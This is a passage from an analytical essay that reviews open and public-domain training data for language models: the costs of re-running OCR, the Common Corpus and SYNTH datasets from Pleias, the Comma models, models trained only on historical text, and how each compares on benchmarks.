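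Rereading has less of an advantage when the only problem is wrong letters. The error rate of dots.mocr is 2.4 per cent, about the same as that of the uncorrected text in the 2026 contest. The contest's winner reduced that text's error rate to 0.5 per cent. The two tests used different pages, so they don't show that correction is the better method, but they give little reason to reread text that is already fairly clean.

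Ehrmann et al. and Kanerva et al. both consider rereading impractical for most libraries, which lack the money to process millions of pages again. The FineBooks prices weaken that objection. The public-domain books Harvard released come to roughly 384 million pages, at about 630 tokens a page, and the computing would cost about $384,000 at a dollar per thousand pages. Getting the images can be harder. Pleias took the Library of Congress newspapers as plain text, for instance, and Langlais et al. recommend OCRonos when the original files are damaged, unavailable or hard to retrieve.

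Better transcription could reduce the number of tokens in the corpus. If the American newspapers in Common Corpus had as few tokens per word as clean English, their total would fall from 199 billion tokens to about 177 billion. New software might make up some of the difference by recovering lines that the old software skipped.

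## Models trained on open text

Pleias trained two small models to find out how well a model can learn from Common Corpus. Langlais and colleagues report that the smaller one has 350 million parameters and was trained on a filtered subset of about one trillion tokens. The larger one has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on the whole corpus once and the subset three times, or about five trillion tokens in all. Training took 2,944 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips for the smaller model and 23,040 hours for the larger one.

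The researchers compared them with small versions of Google's Gemma 3, Meta's XGLM, the Allen Institute's OLMo and BLOOM, which came from an international research project. All three tests were multilingual and gave two options per question, so guessing scores 0.5. MultiBLiMP pairs a correct sentence with one that has a grammatical error, such as a plural subject with a singular verb. XStoryCloze offers two endings to a short story, and XCOPA offers two possible causes or effects of an event.

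| Model | MultiBLiMP | XStoryCloze | XCOPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 350M | 0.774 | 0.509 | 0.533 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.762 | 0.533 | 0.544 |
| XGLM 564M | 0.711 | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| BLOOM 560M | 0.683 | 0.532 | 0.541 |
| Pleias 1.2B | 0.797 | 0.526 | 0.541 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.799 | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| XGLM 1.7B | 0.710 | 0.569 | 0.574 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.699 | 0.517 | 0.518 |

The Pleias models score well on grammar, where the 350-million-parameter model beats everything in the table except Gemma 3 1B and the larger Pleias model. On the other two tests, both Pleias models score barely above chance. The smaller one comes last in its group on both, and the larger one beats only OLMo. Langlais and colleagues conclude that their models perform comparably to others of their size, but that conclusion rests mostly on the grammar scores.

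Beating OLMo is also less impressive than it looks, because OLMo's training data was mainly English. Langlais and colleagues report that OLMo scores 0.704 on the English part of XStoryCloze, while the larger Pleias model scores 0.617. The Pleias model scores higher in ten of the 13 languages, but in most of those ten both models are close to guessing. In fairness to Pleias, the 13 languages don't include French, of which Common Corpus has 275 billion tokens.

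Old books and newspapers make up 44 per cent of the corpus, but Pleias did not train one model with them and another without them, so we can't tell from these scores whether they improved the models, made them worse or had no effect. Pleias also did not train a large model on the corpus.

### How much text a model needs

Common Corpus would be enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, named after the DeepMind model that demonstrated it. Langlais and colleagues still describe it as suitable only for small models. Developers now use far more text than the rule recommends because extra text keeps improving a small model, though more and more slowly.

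Alibaba's Qwen 3 0.6B is the extreme case. The rule prescribes 12 billion tokens for its 600 million parameters, but Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion, 3,000 times as many. At that ratio of 60,000 tokens per parameter, one pass through Common Corpus would be enough for a model with 33 million parameters.

Pleias also far exceeded the rule, training its smaller model on roughly 2,900 tokens per parameter and its larger one on 4,200. A seven-billion-parameter model trained at the higher ratio would need 29 trillion tokens, over 14 times the whole corpus. So a developer could train a 100-billion-parameter model on Common Corpus, but that model would probably perform worse and cost more to run than a much smaller one trained on far more web text.

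### Comparisons with other datasets

*The Common Pile v0.1* compared training sets by training identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. On seven tests of knowledge and common sense, where guessing would average about 29 per cent, the model trained on Common Corpus averaged 37.6 per cent. The Common Pile's own mixture reached 40.8 and FineWeb, a set of filtered web text, reached 43.7. KL3M's government documents had the lowest score, 36.2. All the tests were in English, which put Common Corpus at a disadvantage because it is multilingual.

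Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, removed that disadvantage by using only the English part of Common Corpus. They trained models of four sizes, from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens from each of nine datasets. Common Corpus came last at every size. The Common Pile mixture performed better, but not as well as the best filtered web text.

A third open dataset, *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025), got much closer. It combines 211 billion tokens of openly licensed text, government documents and many synthetic exercises and instructions. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on it solved 53 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The same model solved 6 per cent when trained on the Common Pile mixture and 2 per cent when trained on Common Corpus. The paper concludes that openly licensed human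 writing alone is not enough to teach advanced reasoning.

That is true but incomplete, because the models trained on web text solved only 2 or 3 per cent, so the weakness has little to do with open licences. MixtureVitae also includes GSM8K's practice questions, which gave its model an advantage. In a shorter run, removing the mathematics and instructions cut the score from 47 to 3 per cent, while removing the web text cut it only to 41.

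Makers of competing datasets ran all of these comparisons. The Common Pile team ran the first, and several of the MixtureVitae researchers also worked on *open-sci-ref-0.02*. Even so, in both general comparisons, a small model learned less per token from Common Corpus as released than from well-filtered web text.

Langlais's point about neglected file formats has better support. Hugging Face's FinePDFs dataset contains about three trillion tokens from 475 million PDFs, which web crawls usually drop. Models trained on both PDFs and web text did better than models trained on web text alone. These results are evidence that developers had overlooked useful text, but not that the text is open, because many of the PDFs are under copyright. Three trillion tokens is 1 per cent of Epoch's estimate of the total stock.

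### The Comma models

The largest models in these comparisons have 1.7 billion parameters. For a more realistic test, the Common Pile team trained two seven-billion-parameter models, called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The team first filtered the collection from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8, mostly by discarding code, which left about 460 billion tokens. To reach a trillion, it repeated the sources it considered best up to six times.

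The version of Comma trained on one trillion tokens averaged 54.7 per cent on 11 tests. Meta's first Llama model, with the same number of parameters and about as much training text, averaged 53.4 per cent, and the best of the other four models in that class averaged 54.5. Comma's lead comes from the two programming tests. Without them, it averages 58.9 per cent and Llama 59.9. Comma is stronger on school science and exam questions and weaker on everyday common sense, perhaps because the Common Pile has few personal blogs, hobby pages or tutorials.

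The second Comma model averaged 57.4 per cent, against 55.8 for Llama 2 and 58.8 for a model from DeepSeek. The team trained the Comma model on the same mixture twice, so some sources appeared 16 times. They thought this was too much repetition and expected a mixture designed for two trillion tokens to do better.

This is good evidence against the claim that a competent model needs copyrighted text, at least by the standard of 2023, when the Llama models came out. Qwen 3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3 per cent on the tests used for the first Comma model, and nobody has shown that a model trained only on open text can match that score.

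Comma provides much less evidence about Langlais's favourite sources. The team trained a small model on each of the larger sources separately and found that the amount of text in a source was a poor guide to its quality. It then gave little weight to old books, with four collections of public-domain books supplying 2.1 per cent of Comma's trillion tokens. Patents supplied 4.1 per cent, while scientific papers, Stack Exchange, code, and Wikipedia and its sister sites supplied well over half. The team used no old books or patents in the last phase of training, for which it picked its best sources.

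One of the team's side experiments gave more encouraging results for old text. The team trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using almost entirely patents and public-domain books for the first third, the normal mixture for the second, and the best sources for the last. Books made up about 9 per cent of all the training text and patents 24 per cent. The model averaged 53.5 per cent, compared with 53.8 per cent for a model trained on the normal mixture throughout, with otherwise identical settings.

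A developer can apparently use such text for much of early training with little harm to the final model, which would matter if better text were running out. But the strong final phase may have made up for harm done in the first phase, and the team did not run an experiment to separate the two effects.

### Models trained only on historical text

Several groups have trained models only on old text, usually to get a model with no knowledge of later events. The largest is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also trained a model of the same design on FineWeb, using the same amount of computation.

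On average, talkie does worse than its twin. About half the gap disappears when the researchers leave out questions that would make no sense in 1930. The two models are similar in basic language understanding and handling numbers. Levine and colleagues suspect that bad OCR and the range of subjects in old publications explain the rest of the gap.

They also measured how much OCR harms model performance, which the FineBooks comparison of OCR software had not done. They trained models on different transcriptions of the same historical texts. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on conventional OCR reached only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Cleaning the OCR text with simple search-and-replace rules raised this to 70 per cent.

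This is the strongest evidence for Langlais's view that poor digitization limits the usefulness of old text. If it holds generally, a developer who trains on raw OCR wastes most of the computation, and a simple repair recovers more than half of the loss. However, the figures are an average over 63 tests from one team, and the announcement describes the experiment in a single paragraph. Levine and colleagues are now building their own OCR system because modern ones sometimes insert present-day facts into old text. Those insertions would be a much smaller problem for an ordinary language model.

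The historical models also show how limited the supply is. Talkie was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Ranke-4B, a family of models from a group of economic historians, had the same ratio, with 80 billion tokens for four billion parameters. The model in *A Language Model from 1913* has 7.24 billion parameters and needed 2.6 passes through its 54 billion tokens to reach 19 tokens per parameter. The largest Polish model in *Wieszcz-XIX*, with 349 million parameters, had a ratio of 19 before a second pass. All of these ratios are near the Chinchilla minimum, while developers who use web text train small models at ratios hundreds or thousands of times higher.

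Their general abilities are correspondingly modest. *A Language Model from 1913* reports scores of 43.3 per cent for its own model and 55.8 for talkie on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019 with an eighth of talkie's parameters, scored 50.8, and Qwen 3 4B scored 77.4. Some questions depend on science that the historical models could not have learned.

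Old text is far more useful for training models that will be used on old text. Even the smallest model in *Wieszcz-XIX*, with 47 million parameters, predicted unseen scans of pre-1918 Polish better than two modern Polish models, one of them far larger. Training all three of the paper's models cost about $104. Enlarging the model helped about twice as much as training it on the corpus a second time, so repetition only partly substituted for new text.

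Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, and think this is enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. At 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion tokens would suit a model with 50 billion parameters. A trillion tokens is about a third of 1 per cent of Epoch's estimate.

### SYNTH and the change in Langlais's argument

Pleias itself took a different approach in November 2025 with SYNTH, a synthetic dataset. It started with the 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's volunteers chose as the most important, then added articles in fields such as law and chemistry. Pleias reports 58,698 source articles and about 75 billion tokens, or about 1.3 million tokens per article.

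To produce so much text from so little, Pleias used models it had trained for particular steps. One might turn a passage into a question, and another might find related passages. A further model then writes out the reasoning that leads to an answer. This model is often given the answer but writes as if it had to work it out. Besides encyclopedia questions, the dataset contains arithmetic, editing tasks, conversations and creative writing.

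Pleias trained two models on SYNTH, Baguettotron (321 million parameters) and Monad (56 million). In *SYNTH*, Pleias ranks Baguettotron first for its size on three standard tests, MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K, and HotPotQA (questions that require combining facts from several passages). Langlais adds that the model beat chance on MMLU after fewer than ten billion tokens. This is unusually early, since most of the 1.7-billion-parameter models that Nguyen and colleagues compared were still near chance on MMLU after 300 billion.

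However, exam questions suit a model trained on exercises, and Pleias ran the tests itself. It also used different tests for its earlier models, so the published scores don't allow a direct comparison between Baguettotron and the similarly sized model Pleias trained on Common Corpus.

The final SYNTH training runs took less than 1,000 hours on H100 chips, but the whole project, including generating the text and running experiments, took 20,000, not much less than Pleias used to train its 1.2-billion-parameter model. Langlais accepts this tradeoff, writing in Vintage Data's *Synthetic Pretraining* that "data is compute" and takes up a significant part of the computing budget.

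Langlais's argument changes with SYNTH. The aim of Common Corpus was to find more open text and make it usable. In his December 2025 slides, Langlais explains that because developers can expand data indefinitely, "scale becomes less relevant than data quality, interconnection and extensive documentation". He also gives a blunter reason on a slide headed "Reality hit", which follows those on Common Corpus: "Most people don't care (even regulators)". He seems to mean that few customers or officials care whether training data is open.

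In both positions, careful selection matters more than volume, but the new one hardly depends on libraries. SYNTH draws on Wikipedia, which nearly every developer already uses, and uses none of the old newspapers or administrative records that Langlais had called neglected. He has not abandoned those sources, and Pleias was still enlarging Common Corpus in 2026.

SYNTH also depends on the web indirectly. Pleias relied on openly available models whose developers allow reuse of their output, and names Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-OSS as examples. These models were trained on many trillions of tokens, many of them probably from copyrighted web text. Langlais argues that synthetic text is in the public domain by default because it has no author. The Common Pile team excluded such text, reasoning that nobody has settled whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed work can be freely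 licensed.

The method may also have limits. *SYNTH* concedes that training entirely on synthetic text will not, for now, produce a "gpt-5 at home", and recommends using its small models to prepare information for larger ones. Those larger models still need a large supply of text.
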